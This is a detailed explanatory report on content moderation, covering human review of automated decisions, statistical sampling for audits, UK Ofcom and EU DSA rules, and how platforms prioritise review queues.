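The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and excluded six who did badly on simple screening questions. Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which didn't. They could search for a word, read the matching comments and decide whether to make the word a rule. Each person had to submit at least ten rules and earned a bonus for catching many toxic comments with few false positives.

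The task had four versions. One group saw the model's predictions, a second also saw which words had influenced them, and a third saw all of this plus a list of the most common influential words. The fourth group saw nothing from the model and wrote ordinary keyword rules, which catch every comment that contains a given word. Volunteer moderators on Reddit already use such rules.

On both sites, the rules gave higher precision than the model alone. They also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where participants who saw the list of common words did worse than the keyword group, perhaps because they copied words from the list without checking them properly.

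A stricter threshold would not have made the model accurate enough for Reddit. Even at 0.93, its precision was only 58%, meaning that 42% of the comments it flagged were false positives. The researchers had also tried a version of the model in a real Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to turn it off because it flagged too many acceptable comments.

Conditional delegation seems promising where the model is already fairly good, but the experiment is a limited test of it. The participants weren't moderators, and they wrote about ten rules each in roughly ten minutes. The evaluation also gave precision more weight than recall. Rules based on ten well-chosen insults could have excellent precision and still leave most toxic comments up. A platform could send everything outside the rules to human reviewers, but this would save little work if the rules covered few comments.

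### When a language model should defer

Recent studies have tried to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, so that a person can take over. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to do this. It uses three signals from the language model: the probabilities behind its answer, its stated confidence and whether it chose one of two "inconclusive" answers. One of these means there isn't enough evidence, so a senior reviewer could take the case, and the other means the policy is unclear, which may be a reason to rewrite it.

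In the study, always trusting GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, cost $127 on a set of English texts. Sending posts to people based on its raw confidence cost $132 to $138, and using the second model cost $38.

The $38 can't be the full cost. The test included 150 errors, so the $127 works out to about 85 cents per error. The researchers set the cost of a review at 64% of that, or 54 cents. The second model sent 148 cases to people, and those reviews alone would cost about $80. The published formula seems to count the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the total and then also subtracts its cost.

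With ordinary accounting, the second model would cost roughly $120, close to the cost of always trusting GPT-4o mini, while relying on raw confidence would cost over $200. The second model still looks useful because it apparently caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half as many reviews. But the claim of a large saving over full automation is wrong for this model.

On short videos, the researchers' own figures show clear gains for some language models and none for others. Their analysis also assumes that reviewers are always right, and most of the researchers work for Zefr, a company with a commercial interest in moderation. Hu's results agree on the main question. Reviewing the least confident decisions reduced the error rate among the rest for every model, but the size of the reduction varied a lot.

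### How the Financial Times introduced its tool

The Financial Times took a more cautious approach to its readers' comments. According to Marcela Kunova's *Keeping the conversation clean* (2024), the newspaper didn't have enough moderators to keep comments open on all of the hundreds of stories it published each week. It bought a tool from the Finnish company Utopia Analytics, and the tool was then trained on 200,000 real comments from the newspaper's readers.

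At first, moderators manually checked every decision the tool made. It took a couple of months to get the decisions right. After six months, the community editor said that the tool caught most sexist and racist comments but was "not perfect" and still learning. The moderators kept their jobs and spent more time finding useful comments and story ideas for journalists.

Checking everything at the start avoids the main weakness of the two-threshold rule, because people also see the decisions the software is confident about. A newspaper can do this for a few months, but a platform with billions of posts would have to use a sample. Even the newspaper would need to keep checking some decisions after the trial, since readers may find new ways around the software.

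It's hard to tell how well the rollout worked. The article gives no error rate, and Utopia Analytics sponsored the series, although it reportedly had no editorial input. The newspaper received no significant complaints about unfair rejections, but some readers whose comments never appeared may have given up without complaining.

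## Random checks of automated decisions

The Financial Times at first checked every automated decision. Platforms too large to do this can check a random sample instead. This works much like an opinion poll, but it gets harder when errors are rare or when reviewers make mistakes themselves.

### Setting up the check

The platform first has to define which decisions it is checking, such as "posts that the nudity classifier removed in the EU in September". It also has to choose whether to assess the software's original decisions or the outcomes after appeals, because successful appeals will already have corrected some errors.

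Removed posts and posts left up need separate samples, since wrongful removals occur only in the first group and missed violations only in the second. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doing Audits Right?* that the public posts outside researchers can usually collect leave out anything the platform has taken down. In research they cite, the availability of public posts also fell by about 2% a month over the first 18 months. It is therefore best to select posts as decisions are made and save copies immediately.

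The decisions to be checked have to be selected at random. The simplest way is to give every decision the same probability of selection, say one in a thousand, and have software draw a random number for each. If a manager picks interesting cases instead, or a team takes its sample from appeals, the error rate in the sample will probably differ from the rate across all decisions by an unknown amount.

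Reviewers shouldn't see what the software decided. If they know that every post in the queue is a removal, they can guess the decision, so it helps to mix in posts that the software left up. Reviewers do need the rest of the context. Sekwenz and colleagues give the example of a short reply that agrees to do something, which looks harmless until one reads the antisemitic posts before it.

Google researchers Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) raise a related problem in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*. Reviewers sometimes work in sequence and can see their colleagues' decisions. A company could test whether this matters by hiding earlier verdicts from a randomly chosen group. If it can't run an experiment, the researchers suggest using difference-in-differences. Suppose a team that stops seeing earlier verdicts cuts its error rate from 8% to 5%, while a team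 with no such change goes from 8% to 7% (these numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below). Hiding the verdicts then seems to explain two of the three percentage points, provided the teams' error rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### What a sample of 1,000 can tell

Say the software removed one million posts, and reviewers find 30 mistakes in a random 1,000. The best estimate of the error rate is 3%, or 30,000 wrong removals. Another random 1,000 would probably contain a few more mistakes or a few fewer, so the estimate needs a range. The usual 95% interval is:

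p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

p is the share of mistakes in the sample, and n is the number of posts in it. The interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.1%, or 19,000 to 41,000 wrong removals. If the company repeated the check many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula doesn't include the total number of removals, so a random sample of 1,000 gives about as precise an estimate for 100 million removals as for one million. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many reviews. To get this estimate to within half a percentage point, people would have to review about 4,500 posts.

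If reviewers find no mistakes at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean sample. For 1,000 posts the answer is about 0.3%, so there could still be 3,000 wrong removals among the million. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size.)

### Small languages need their own samples

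A system can work well on average but badly for one group of users. A random sample of 1,000 decisions includes only about ten in a language with 1% of the traffic. Even if the software was right all ten times, by the same reasoning its error rate in that language could be as high as 26%.

A platform can measure the error rate for a small language more precisely with stratified sampling, in which it divides decisions into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose it samples 500 removals in the small language and 1,000 in all the others. Reviewers find 100 mistakes in the first sample (20%) and 20 in the second (2%). The estimate for the small language is accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to show a serious problem there.

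Stratified samples need weighting before they are combined. Adding them up gives 120 mistakes in 1,500 posts, or 8%, which is far too high because the small language supplied a third of the sample but only 1% of traffic. Weighting by share of traffic gives an overall error rate of 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.2%.

Platforms could also divide decisions by country, type of content or rule. Sekwenz and colleagues caution that dividing them into too many groups leaves some too small to interpret. Platforms could sensibly draw separate samples for the groups whose results someone would act on.

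### Looking for what the system missed

Missed violations are harder to find than wrongful removals, especially when violations are rare. If 0.05% of the posts left up break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 of those posts will contain about five violations, and a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

One person reviewing a post a minute can check 10,000 posts in about a month, which a big company can easily afford. But if the reviewer finds five violations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.016% to 0.12%. On a platform with 100 million unflagged posts, that means about 16,000 to 117,000 missed violations.

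The platform can sample posts more heavily if they scored just below the classifier's threshold for action, because they are more likely to break a rule than posts that scored near zero. To correct for this uneven sampling, it counts each violation it finds as one divided by the post's chance of selection, so a violation with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20.

Here is how this might work for one million posts that the software left up:

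| Classifier score | Posts | Chance of selection | Posts reviewed | Violations found | Each one stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 40,000 | 1 in 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 20 | 380 |
| Lower | 960,000 | 1 in 120 | 8,000 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 10,000 | 20 | | 500 |

The reviewers find 20 violations instead of the five expected from a simple random sample of the same size. In this example, the design is about as precise as a simple random sample of 23,000 posts. If the platform correctly removed 2,000 posts in the same period, it caught 2,000 of about 2,500 violations, a recall of 80%.

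The estimate is least certain for the low-scoring group. Finding one violation in a sample of 8,000 posts is compatible with anything from three to about 670 violations among the group's 960,000 posts, and finding a second would have raised the total estimate from 500 to 620. The classifier gave these violations low scores, so its scores can't help reviewers find them. If the platform reviewed only posts with higher scores, it would be assuming that the low-scoring group contains no violations, because no weighting can account for posts that had no chance of being selected.

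Prevalence can also be measured as the share of views that go to violating posts. A violating post that 50,000 people saw surely matters more than one that three people saw. A platform can sample views at random, which gives each post a chance of selection proportional to its views. If 0.05% of posts break a rule but get on average ten times as many views as the average post, they account for about 0.5% of views. Both figures are correct, and a company can make itself look better by reporting the lower one.

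### When the reviewers are wrong

The calculations so far treat the reviewers' answers as correct. A common way to check their reliability is to have several people judge the same posts. Sekwenz and colleagues propose that at least two people classify each item and that a team of experts settle disagreements.

The share of posts on which reviewers agree can be misleading if nearly all of them get the same answer. If two reviewers each call 95% of removals correct, they would agree on 90.5% of posts even if they answered at random in those proportions. Yang and colleagues use a measure called Fleiss' kappa that takes this into account:

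κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 95% of posts and would agree on 90.5% by chance, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Yang and colleagues tried this on synthetic data in which three reviewers answered nine questions about 1,528 products. Kappa was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another, which might mean that the second question was badly designed. Overall kappa was about 0.47. They call this the agreement rate in their conclusion, but it isn't the share of products on which the reviewers agreed. Because the data are synthetic, the results don't measure how consistent real moderators are.

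High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since people with the same bad training may make the same mistakes. To measure accuracy, a platform can ask a panel of experts to decide some of the audited cases again with plenty of time, or plant test items with known answers. In an audit of removals, it needs to measure both sensitivity, the share of wrong removals that reviewers recognise as wrong, and specificity, the share of correct removals that they recognise as correct.

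Suppose reviewers call 5% of removals wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected error rate is:

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

For example, if 26 of 1,000 removals are wrong, reviewers catch about 21 of them. They also mistakenly mark 3% of the 974 correct removals as wrong, which adds about 29. Of the roughly 50 software errors they report, more than half are therefore the reviewers' own mistakes.

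Sampling uncertainty alone gives this estimate a range of about 0.8% to 4.4%. The estimate depends even more on the specificity figure. The corrected rate would be zero if specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, and 5.1% if it were 0.99. A company that audits a fairly accurate system therefore needs a very precise estimate of its reviewers' false alarm rate, which may require checking several thousand of their decisions. The problem is worse for rare violations among unflagged posts, where even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce more false alarms than there are real violations. It makes sense to have a second person confirm every violation that reviewers find in that group.

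### Adding a language model's labels

A language model can label far more posts than people can, but Hu's results suggest that its labels aren't reliable enough to replace the human sample. Statisticians can still use such labels through a method called prediction-powered inference. The model labels a large number of posts, people label a small random sample of them, and statisticians use the difference between the two sets of labels in that sample to correct the model's overall figure.

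Suppose a model labels 4.0% of 100,000 removals as wrong. People review a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and find 30 mistakes (3.0%). The model labeled 38 of the same 1,000 as wrong (3.8%). It seems to overstate the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.0 − 0.8, or 3.2%.

How much this helps depends on how often the model and the reviewers disagree about individual posts. If they agree on 27 of the mistakes, they disagree about 14 posts in the sample, and the interval is about 2.5% to 3.9%, roughly what a human sample of 2,000 would give. If the model instead labels 58 of the 1,000 removals as mistakes but catches only 25 of the 30 real ones, it disagrees with the reviewers about 38 posts, and the combined estimate is slightly less precise than the human sample alone. Statisticians can avoid this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less informative.

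The correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. But it doesn't remove the reviewers' own errors. If they wrongly accept posts in an unfamiliar dialect, the combined estimate will contain the same error, with a narrower confidence interval.

If the same model, or a closely related one, is used for both moderation and the audit, it may repeat its original mistakes and label nearly every removal correct. The human sample would still reveal the problem, but the model's labels would add almost nothing. For violations the system missed, a different model might be more useful for choosing what people review. A post that the moderation system scored near zero but the second model labels a violation should have a higher chance of selection.

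### Acting on the result

As with Griffin and Stallman's samples of complaints, a random check doesn't correct errors in the cases it leaves out. If about 30,000 of a million removals were wrong, the platform can restore the 30 posts that reviewers found, but nearly all the others stay down.

A platform can trace some of the mistakes outside the sample if they share a cause with those in it. Suppose 12 of the 30 mistakes in the sample came from one bad hash in the matching database. The platform can delete the hash, look up every removal it caused and restore those posts. If the mistakes instead cluster just above the removal threshold, the platform could raise the threshold and send the affected posts to reviewers. If the other 18 mistakes have nothing obvious in common, people affected by similar ones still depend on appeals. Engineers might also use the sampled posts as training data,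 but that alone won't restore any removed posts.

After a change, the platform needs a fresh sample, and collecting one large enough to show an improvement will probably take time. A drop from 30 mistakes in 1,000 decisions to 20 in the next 1,000 could easily be chance, but the same drop in the error rate with samples of 4,000, from 120 mistakes to 80, would be fairly convincing.

### Ofcom's "appropriate proportion"

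In the UK, two measures in Ofcom's codes of practice recommend that companies use hash matching to find intimate images that someone shares, or threatens to share, without consent. They also recommend that human moderators review an "appropriate proportion" of the detected content. Measure ICU C14 covers services on which users share content, and according to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), ICS C8 covers large general search engines.

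*Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (Ofcom, 2026) applies ICU C14 to high-risk services that host pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It also applies the measure to large services with a medium or high risk.

The measures have been in force since 30 September 2026, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Companies may use other measures if these meet the same legal duties. On 2 November, a new edition of the user-to-user code added rules on responding to crises. Ofcom published draft guidance explaining "appropriate proportion" in May. It adopted the final version on 9 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released draft guidance on human review*.

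Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) distinguishes two purposes of human review. In moderation, a person decides whether a particular image is illegal. In quality assurance, people reassess a sample of detected images and the decisions software and moderators made about them, to find out how well the system works.

A hash is unverified if nobody had confirmed that its image was intimate image abuse when the hash entered the database. The first time an image matches an unverified hash, the service should review the image before treating it as illegal. The draft guidance lets software do this review if the software can determine whether the image is intimate. For later matches, and for any match with a verified hash, the service may remove the image immediately if it has enough confidence in the technology.

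Ofcom sets no percentage for either kind of review. The draft guidance lists circumstances that should change the amount:

| Circumstance | Human review |
|---|---|
| Perceptual matching set to catch as many altered copies as possible | More |
| Unverified hashes | More, unless other technology verifies the content |
| Results that differ from what the company expected | More quality assurance |
| A mistake could cost the user their account or income, especially if it is hard to reverse | Probably more |
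| High confidence in the technology, and review would delay removal | Possibly less |

Ofcom is right, statistically, not to set a percentage. One percent of 2,000 detected images is 20, which is too few to learn much, while 1% of 20 million is 200,000, which is more than an estimate of the error rate would normally need. But Ofcom could have asked companies to estimate the false positive rate to within a set margin, such as one percentage point. Without that requirement, a company can argue that it reviews very little because it trusts the technology, even though it has hardly any evidence for that trust. The draft guidance does at least tie the allocation of reviewers to documented performance. Under the code, companies should also review the technology's performance at least every six months and keep a written record of how they balanced precision against recall.

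The draft guidance also says that proper quality assurance is likely to require human review of content that automated systems did not detect. Companies can find this content through user reports, complaints, stratified sampling and other means. Reports and complaints can reveal individual misses, but companies need sampling to estimate how common misses are.

Ofcom counts an undetected image as a false negative only if the technology, as currently configured, was meant to detect it. An intimate image whose hash was never in the database presumably doesn't count. A service could therefore report almost no false negatives while hosting many illegal images, and it would need a separate estimate of prevalence to find out how many.

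Nobody knows yet how strictly Ofcom will interpret "appropriate". By late October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two adult sites. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a log of developments by the law firm Reed Smith, the investigations concern the sites' risk assessments and whether they used hash matching or an alternative at all.

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom published decisions on a much larger set of measures. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) summarises them and lists no change to the rule on intimate images. The new measures recommend hash matching for terrorist content and extend it to more services for child sexual abuse material. Some services should also use technology that can detect abuse images nobody has identified before. The government put the changes before Parliament the same day, and Cyprus Mail's *UK regulator orders tougher action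 on child abuse material* (2026) reports that Ofcom expects them to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves.

Random checks matter more when a classifier looks for new images than when hash matching finds known ones. When hash matching makes a mistake, a reviewer can often compare the image with the original or trace the problem to a particular hash. A new image has no original to compare it with, so the company has to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

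### Sampling in audits under the Digital Services Act

Under the DSA, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess their risks to society every year. An independent auditor, usually a firm such as KPMG, EY or Deloitte, checks whether they comply with the law. A separate EU regulation governs the auditors' methods.

That regulation treats sampling as a way to reduce "detection risk", the risk that an auditor misses a misstatement that matters for the verdict. Auditors must use representative samples, explain how they chose the sample size and method, and consider regional and linguistic differences. As Sekwenz and colleagues note, there is no universal definition of a representative sample, so a lot depends on the auditor's judgement.

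They recommend samples from every member state in its own languages, with extra samples before elections. The workload seems manageable. If two people each reviewed 1,000 posts in every one of the EU's 24 official languages, at a minute per post, they would need 800 hours in total for one type of risk. Long videos and legal questions would take much more time, and auditors would have to repeat the work for other risks.

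The early reports were uneven. Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 reports from 2023 and considered Snapchat's the best example. The company draws a random sample every day to estimate how much content breaks its rules or the law, and it states a margin of error of 5%. This could mean five percentage points, which would be useless for violations that make up a fraction of a percent of content. It could also mean 5% of the estimate itself, which would be impressive but would require a simple random sample of about three million items at a prevalence of 0.05%.

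YouTube also has people review random samples to estimate how many violations its systems failed to detect. It describes the samples as "statistically significant" without giving their size. Statistical significance is a property of results, so readers can't judge from the phrase how precise the estimate is.

LinkedIn uses weekly or monthly "positive samples" to measure the precision of its software. These samples are probably drawn from everything the software detected, not just from false positives as Sekwenz and colleagues assume, because precision can't be calculated from mistakes alone. Either way, they don't show what the software missed. Pinterest mentions "calibrated sampling" as part of its error analysis, and Meta refers only to "continuous testing".

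TikTok looked for election misinformation mainly in top-rated videos and around high-priority events. This is a reasonable way to find harmful videos that many people are watching, but it can't provide a platform-wide error rate because the company chose where to look.

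## Deciding what people review first

TikTok's focus on popular videos is a sensible use of reviewers' time, although it is a poor way to measure errors. Users keep seeing a harmful post until someone reviews it. If a platform has more posts than its reviewers can check and they start with the oldest, some very damaging posts will stay up for hours.

A platform can instead score each waiting post by multiplying three estimates: the probability that it breaks a rule, how severe the violation would be, and how many more views it will get if nobody acts. Past views don't count, because a reviewer can't undo them. Here are three invented posts:

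| Post | Probability | Severity | Expected further views | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video that may contain hate speech | 0.3 | 10 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Threat to someone's life | 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Insult | 0.9 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

Reviewers check the video before the insult, even though the video probably breaks no rule. This order seems reasonable because checking the video will prevent more harm on average.

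Review time matters too. Suppose the video takes ten minutes to check and the insult half a minute. If the reviewer starts with the insult, the video waits an extra 30 seconds, but if the reviewer starts with the video, the insult waits ten minutes. Dividing each score by the review time gives 3,600 per minute for the insult and 1,500 for the video, so the insult should go first. (Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule. It assumes that harm builds up steadily while a post waits.)

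### Emergencies need their own queue

The threat to life comes second in the table, and on a busy platform hundreds of popular videos could be ahead of it. Giving the threat a higher severity doesn't solve the problem, because it would need a severity above 500 to overtake the video above it, and above 5,000 to overtake a similar video with 50,000 expected views. Multiplying by views makes little sense here because the danger to the victim hardly depends on how many people read the threat.

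It's better to put posts that threaten harm in a separate queue with its own reviewers, who can order them by how likely the threat is to be real and how soon someone could get hurt. Some of these posts may also need to be reported to the police.

The platform then has to decide how suspicious a post must be to enter the urgent queue. Suppose users post 20 real threats a day. A strict classifier finds 18 of them and also flags 500 harmless posts. At two minutes per post, reviewing everything it flags takes about 17 hours. A looser classifier finds 19 threats but flags 20,000 harmless posts, which raises the review time to about 670 hours. Unless the platform hires many more reviewers, the looser classifier will probably delay help for the 18 victims whose threats the strict one would have found.

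An urgent queue also needs someone on duty at all hours, especially for livestreams. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that services should make it obvious to their moderators when a user reports a livestream with a risk of imminent physical harm, and should have human moderators available at all times to act on these reports. On 16 November 2026 the regulator dropped the proposal for human moderators because it was "uncertain" whether it would be effective, according to LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams*.

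Ofcom is keeping the plan to let users report such streams. It also pointed to the government's plans to ban under-16s from some social media and restrict livestreaming for under-18s. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called the decision "deeply worrying". A reporting button probably won't help much if a stream lasts 20 minutes and nobody reads the report for an hour. The restrictions for children also won't protect adults in danger.

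Regulators can also set a deadline for a whole category of content. In late November Ofcom proposed that services should take down intimate images shared without consent as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours after a report. The consultation runs until 20 January 2027. A deadline protects victims whose images have few viewers and would otherwise get low priority. But 48 hours is a long time for an image that is spreading quickly, so platforms would still need to prioritise reports within that limit.

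### Ofcom's factors and trusted flaggers

Ofcom's code on illegal content recommends that large services, and smaller ones with several significant risks, have a policy for prioritising review. The policy should consider at least how quickly content is spreading, how severe it may be and how likely it is to be illegal. These are close to the three factors in the score, but Ofcom doesn't tell companies to multiply them or give any other formula.

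Services should consider whether a trusted flagger reported content when judging how likely it is to be illegal. In the UK, a trusted flagger can be an organisation that Ofcom recommends. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) explains that it can also be anyone the company reasonably considers an expert and gives a dedicated reporting channel.

Under Article 22 of the DSA, national regulators in the EU can give trusted flagger status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and report content carefully and accurately. Platforms must prioritise trusted flaggers' notices within the flaggers' areas of expertise and decide on them without undue delay, but they still make their own decisions about the content. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform can tell the regulator, which can suspend the flagger's status while it investigates.

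The two approaches can put posts in different orders. Suppose a trusted flagger's report raises the probability that a post is illegal from 0.3 to 0.9. In a queue based on the score, this triples the post's priority, but a minor violation with few viewers would still be near the bottom. Under the DSA, the notice gets priority regardless of severity. Article 22 doesn't specify how platforms should weigh a trusted flagger's report of a fake handbag against another user's report of a death threat, though presumably it doesn't require them to review the handbag first.

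### When a crisis fills the queue

During a crisis, a platform may receive far more posts than usual, and its scores may become less reliable. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 posts an hour and normally receive 900. If a riot raises the number they receive to 1,500 an hour for ten hours, 5,000 posts will be waiting at the end. When the rate returns to 900, reviewers can clear only 100 of the waiting posts an hour, so the backlog will last another 50 hours.

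Ofcom's rules on crises, in force since 2 November, are meant to address this kind of situation. Ofcom gave the example of the riots that followed the Southport murders in 2024. A crisis must involve a serious threat to public safety in the UK and have a likely link to a significant rise in certain kinds of illegal content or content harmful to children. The rules apply to services with a high risk of such content and to large services with a medium risk.

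These companies should decide in advance how they will recognise a crisis and who will respond. Warning signs might include a rise in complaints, news reports, or information from the police or trusted flaggers. Ofcom suggests that companies could then reassign or add moderators and update the moderators' instructions. They could also run "proactive sweeps", in which people look through popular content connected with the crisis. Sweeps seem particularly useful because a classifier may give a low score to a rumour or slogan that wasn't in its training data. Large services should also give the police a direct way to contact them.

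These measures are meant to be temporary. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if it continues, the company should record its key decisions and assess whether the plan still works. Some organisations wanted the rules to cover pandemics and environmental disasters, but Ofcom said it couldn't include events without a direct link to illegal content or content harmful to children. It also left out fraud and child sexual abuse because they are constant problems that need routine work. However, reports of fraud will wait longer if a company moves its fraud reviewers to riot posts, and the rules don't set how many reviewers should keep working on fraud.

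### Posts that wait forever, false flags and large accounts

Even without a crisis, a platform that always reviews the highest-scoring posts first may never get to some posts. If 1,000 posts arrive every hour and reviewers can check 900, the bottom tenth will wait indefinitely. Their scores may also fall while they wait, because most posts get fewer views as they get older.

The platform could raise a post's score the longer it waits, or reserve some reviewers' time for the oldest posts. Either change would be fairer, but 100 posts an hour would still go unreviewed. To fix that, the company has to hire more people or let software decide more cases. It can't lawfully leave users' reports unanswered in the EU, because the DSA requires timely decisions on notices of illegal content.

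Users can also manipulate the review order. Suppose a post has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, and the system doubles the odds with each flag. Ten flags raise the estimate to 91%. That might be right if ten people flagged the post independently, but if they all belong to a group that wants to silence a journalist, the platform learns little more from ten flags than from one. Counting them as one gives an estimate of about 2%. Some platforms might also hide heavily flagged posts until someone reviews them, so the group could suppress the journalist's post at least temporarily.

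Platforms can look for groups of accounts that repeatedly flag the same people, and give less weight to flaggers who are often wrong. Under Article 23 of the DSA, they must also, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. Ignoring every sudden burst of flags would be a mistake, though, since an awful post can also attract hundreds in a few minutes.

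Multiplying by views unfairly favours posts by large accounts, so reviewers may see a celebrity's mildly offensive joke before they see classmates bullying a teenager in front of 30 people. One remedy is to use the square root of views, so that a post with 100 times the audience gets only ten times the weight. In the example above, this gives the threat a score of about 424, the video 212 and the insult 57. The threat now comes first, but a similar video with 50,000 expected views would score 671 and outrank it, so platforms still need the urgent queue. Small languages may also need separate queues, because even their most popular posts have relatively few viewers.

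Platforms can also reduce the harm from waiting by not recommending suspicious posts until someone has checked them. Ofcom originally proposed this for users in general. According to the online safety minister (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*), the version now before Parliament protects children from suspected illegal content in recommended feeds while services assess it. Holding a post back lowers its expected views and therefore its score, so a harmless video could stay out of children's feeds for weeks because nobody considers it urgent. To prevent this, the platform could add the harm of wrongly restricting a post to that post's score.

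### Using language models to order the queue

A language model can estimate how likely a post is to break a rule and how severe the violation would be. In their 2026 papers, Bachar and colleagues, Hu, and Yadav studied which decisions a model should pass to people. Their findings on overconfidence also matter for choosing which of those decisions people review first.

Temperature scaling, the correction that Hu tested, doesn't change the order of a queue ranked only by the probability of a violation. But it can change the order when the platform multiplies that probability by severity. Suppose a model gives an insult a probability of 0.95 and a possible threat 0.05. The insult has a severity of 2 and the threat 20, and both have the same expected views. The insult comes first, with a score of 1.9 to the threat's 1.0. If the model is overconfident, temperature scaling might change the probabilities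 to 0.81 and 0.19. The threat then comes first, with a score of about 3.8 to the insult's 1.6.

A platform would also need to test the severity ratings separately. A model that is good at recognising threats could still be bad at judging which of two threats is more serious.

### Borrowing a method from lawyers

In large lawsuits, lawyers may have to find nearly all the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands. With technology-assisted review, they mark a few documents as relevant or not, software learns from their decisions and chooses the next ones to read, and the process repeats. In an early test of this method for moderation, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (*TAR on Social Media*, 2021) simulated it on 115,737 Wikipedia comments and 61,232 pairs of posts from the question-and-answer site ASKfm. People had already labelled all of them for personal attacks or cyberbullying.

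For each type of abuse, the software started with one abusive example and one non-abusive example. It then chose items in batches of 100 or 200, either at random, by highest score or by greatest uncertainty. The researchers counted how many items, including those used to train the software, people would have to review to find 80% of the abuse.

Choosing the most uncertain items worked best overall. Compared with random choice, after about 8,000 training items in batches of 100, it reduced the average total number of reviews from 47,106 to 21,144 on Wikipedia (55%) and from 42,385 to 30,441 on ASKfm (28%). Choosing the highest-scoring items was nearly as good on ASKfm but needed 25,950 reviews on Wikipedia. Early on, it was worse than random choice on Wikipedia, probably because the software kept picking similar attacks and learned little from them. The reported savings are 20% to 55%.

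These savings may not carry over to a live platform. The simulation had no new posts or time limits, and it counted a minor insult the same as a serious threat. It also used a simple model that learned from word counts, whereas a current language model would need far fewer initial examples. The method probably suits a fixed backlog best, such as old posts that a platform has to check after changing a rule. In a live queue, the posts most useful for training the software may not be the ones that people need to remove first.

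### Asking people for more before they join the queue

A platform can also shorten the queue by asking users to do more before a person reviews their case. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tried this in *AppealMod* with people whom volunteer moderators had banned from Reddit communities. Users could appeal with a short message, but moderators spent a lot of time investigating appeals, some of which were abusive.

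The researchers worked with moderators to design an appeal system that asks banned users about their past behaviour and whether they understand the community's rules. Moderators don't see the appeal until the user has answered. They then decide every completed appeal themselves and can talk to the user directly.

In a four-month experiment on r/pics, a community with more than 29 million users, the researchers randomly assigned appeals to the new system or Reddit's usual process. About 70% of users in the new system abandoned their appeals, including 91.3% of those who had used toxic language. Moderators therefore reviewed only about 30% of the appeals but granted roughly as many as under the usual process.

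This is encouraging, because moderators would probably have granted fewer appeals if many people with good cases had given up. But the numbers could also match if some people with good cases gave up while better information helped others succeed. People who struggle with written English might be especially likely to give up.

It's also unclear whether a large platform could require such a form in the EU. Under Article 20 of the DSA, complaint systems must be easy to use but should also help people submit precise and well-supported complaints. A few relevant questions would probably be allowed, but a long questionnaire might not be.

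Extra questions would be much riskier for people reporting abuse. Atreja and colleagues cite research in which users already found reporting harassment burdensome, and someone who has just received a death threat shouldn't have to fill in a long form before a moderator sees the threat.

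## Human confirmation of potentially criminal content

Removing a death threat may not be enough to protect the person it targets. The platform may also have to tell the police. It can restore a wrongly removed post in seconds, but if it wrongly reports someone, officers may search that person's phone and home, and the suspicion may outlast the investigation. Yet if the platform waits until it is certain, it may leave a victim in danger.

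Platforms can have software hide a suspected child abuse image immediately while a person decides whether to report the user who uploaded it. This stops the image from spreading during the review, but the delay in reporting could still leave a child with an abuser.

### Known images, new images and conversations

How much a reviewer can add depends on how the company found the content. The most certain cases are exact hash matches with images that child protection organisations have verified, because the two files are almost certainly identical. A perceptual match is less certain, because it depends on how much difference the company allows between the images. Whoever verified the original may also have misjudged it.

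A classifier has to estimate whether a new image shows a child and whether it is sexual. Even a very low error rate produces many false alarms, because nearly all images are innocent.

In an invented example, people send a billion pictures, of which 10,000 show abuse. A classifier finds 90% of the abuse and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 10,000. It flags 9,000 abuse images and about 100,000 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Reviewers then confirm 95% of the flagged abuse images and 1% of the flagged innocent ones, so the company reports 8,550 abuse images and about 1,000 innocent ones. Human review has prevented about 99,000 false reports, but roughly one report in ten is still wrong, and the reviewers have dismissed 450 real cases.

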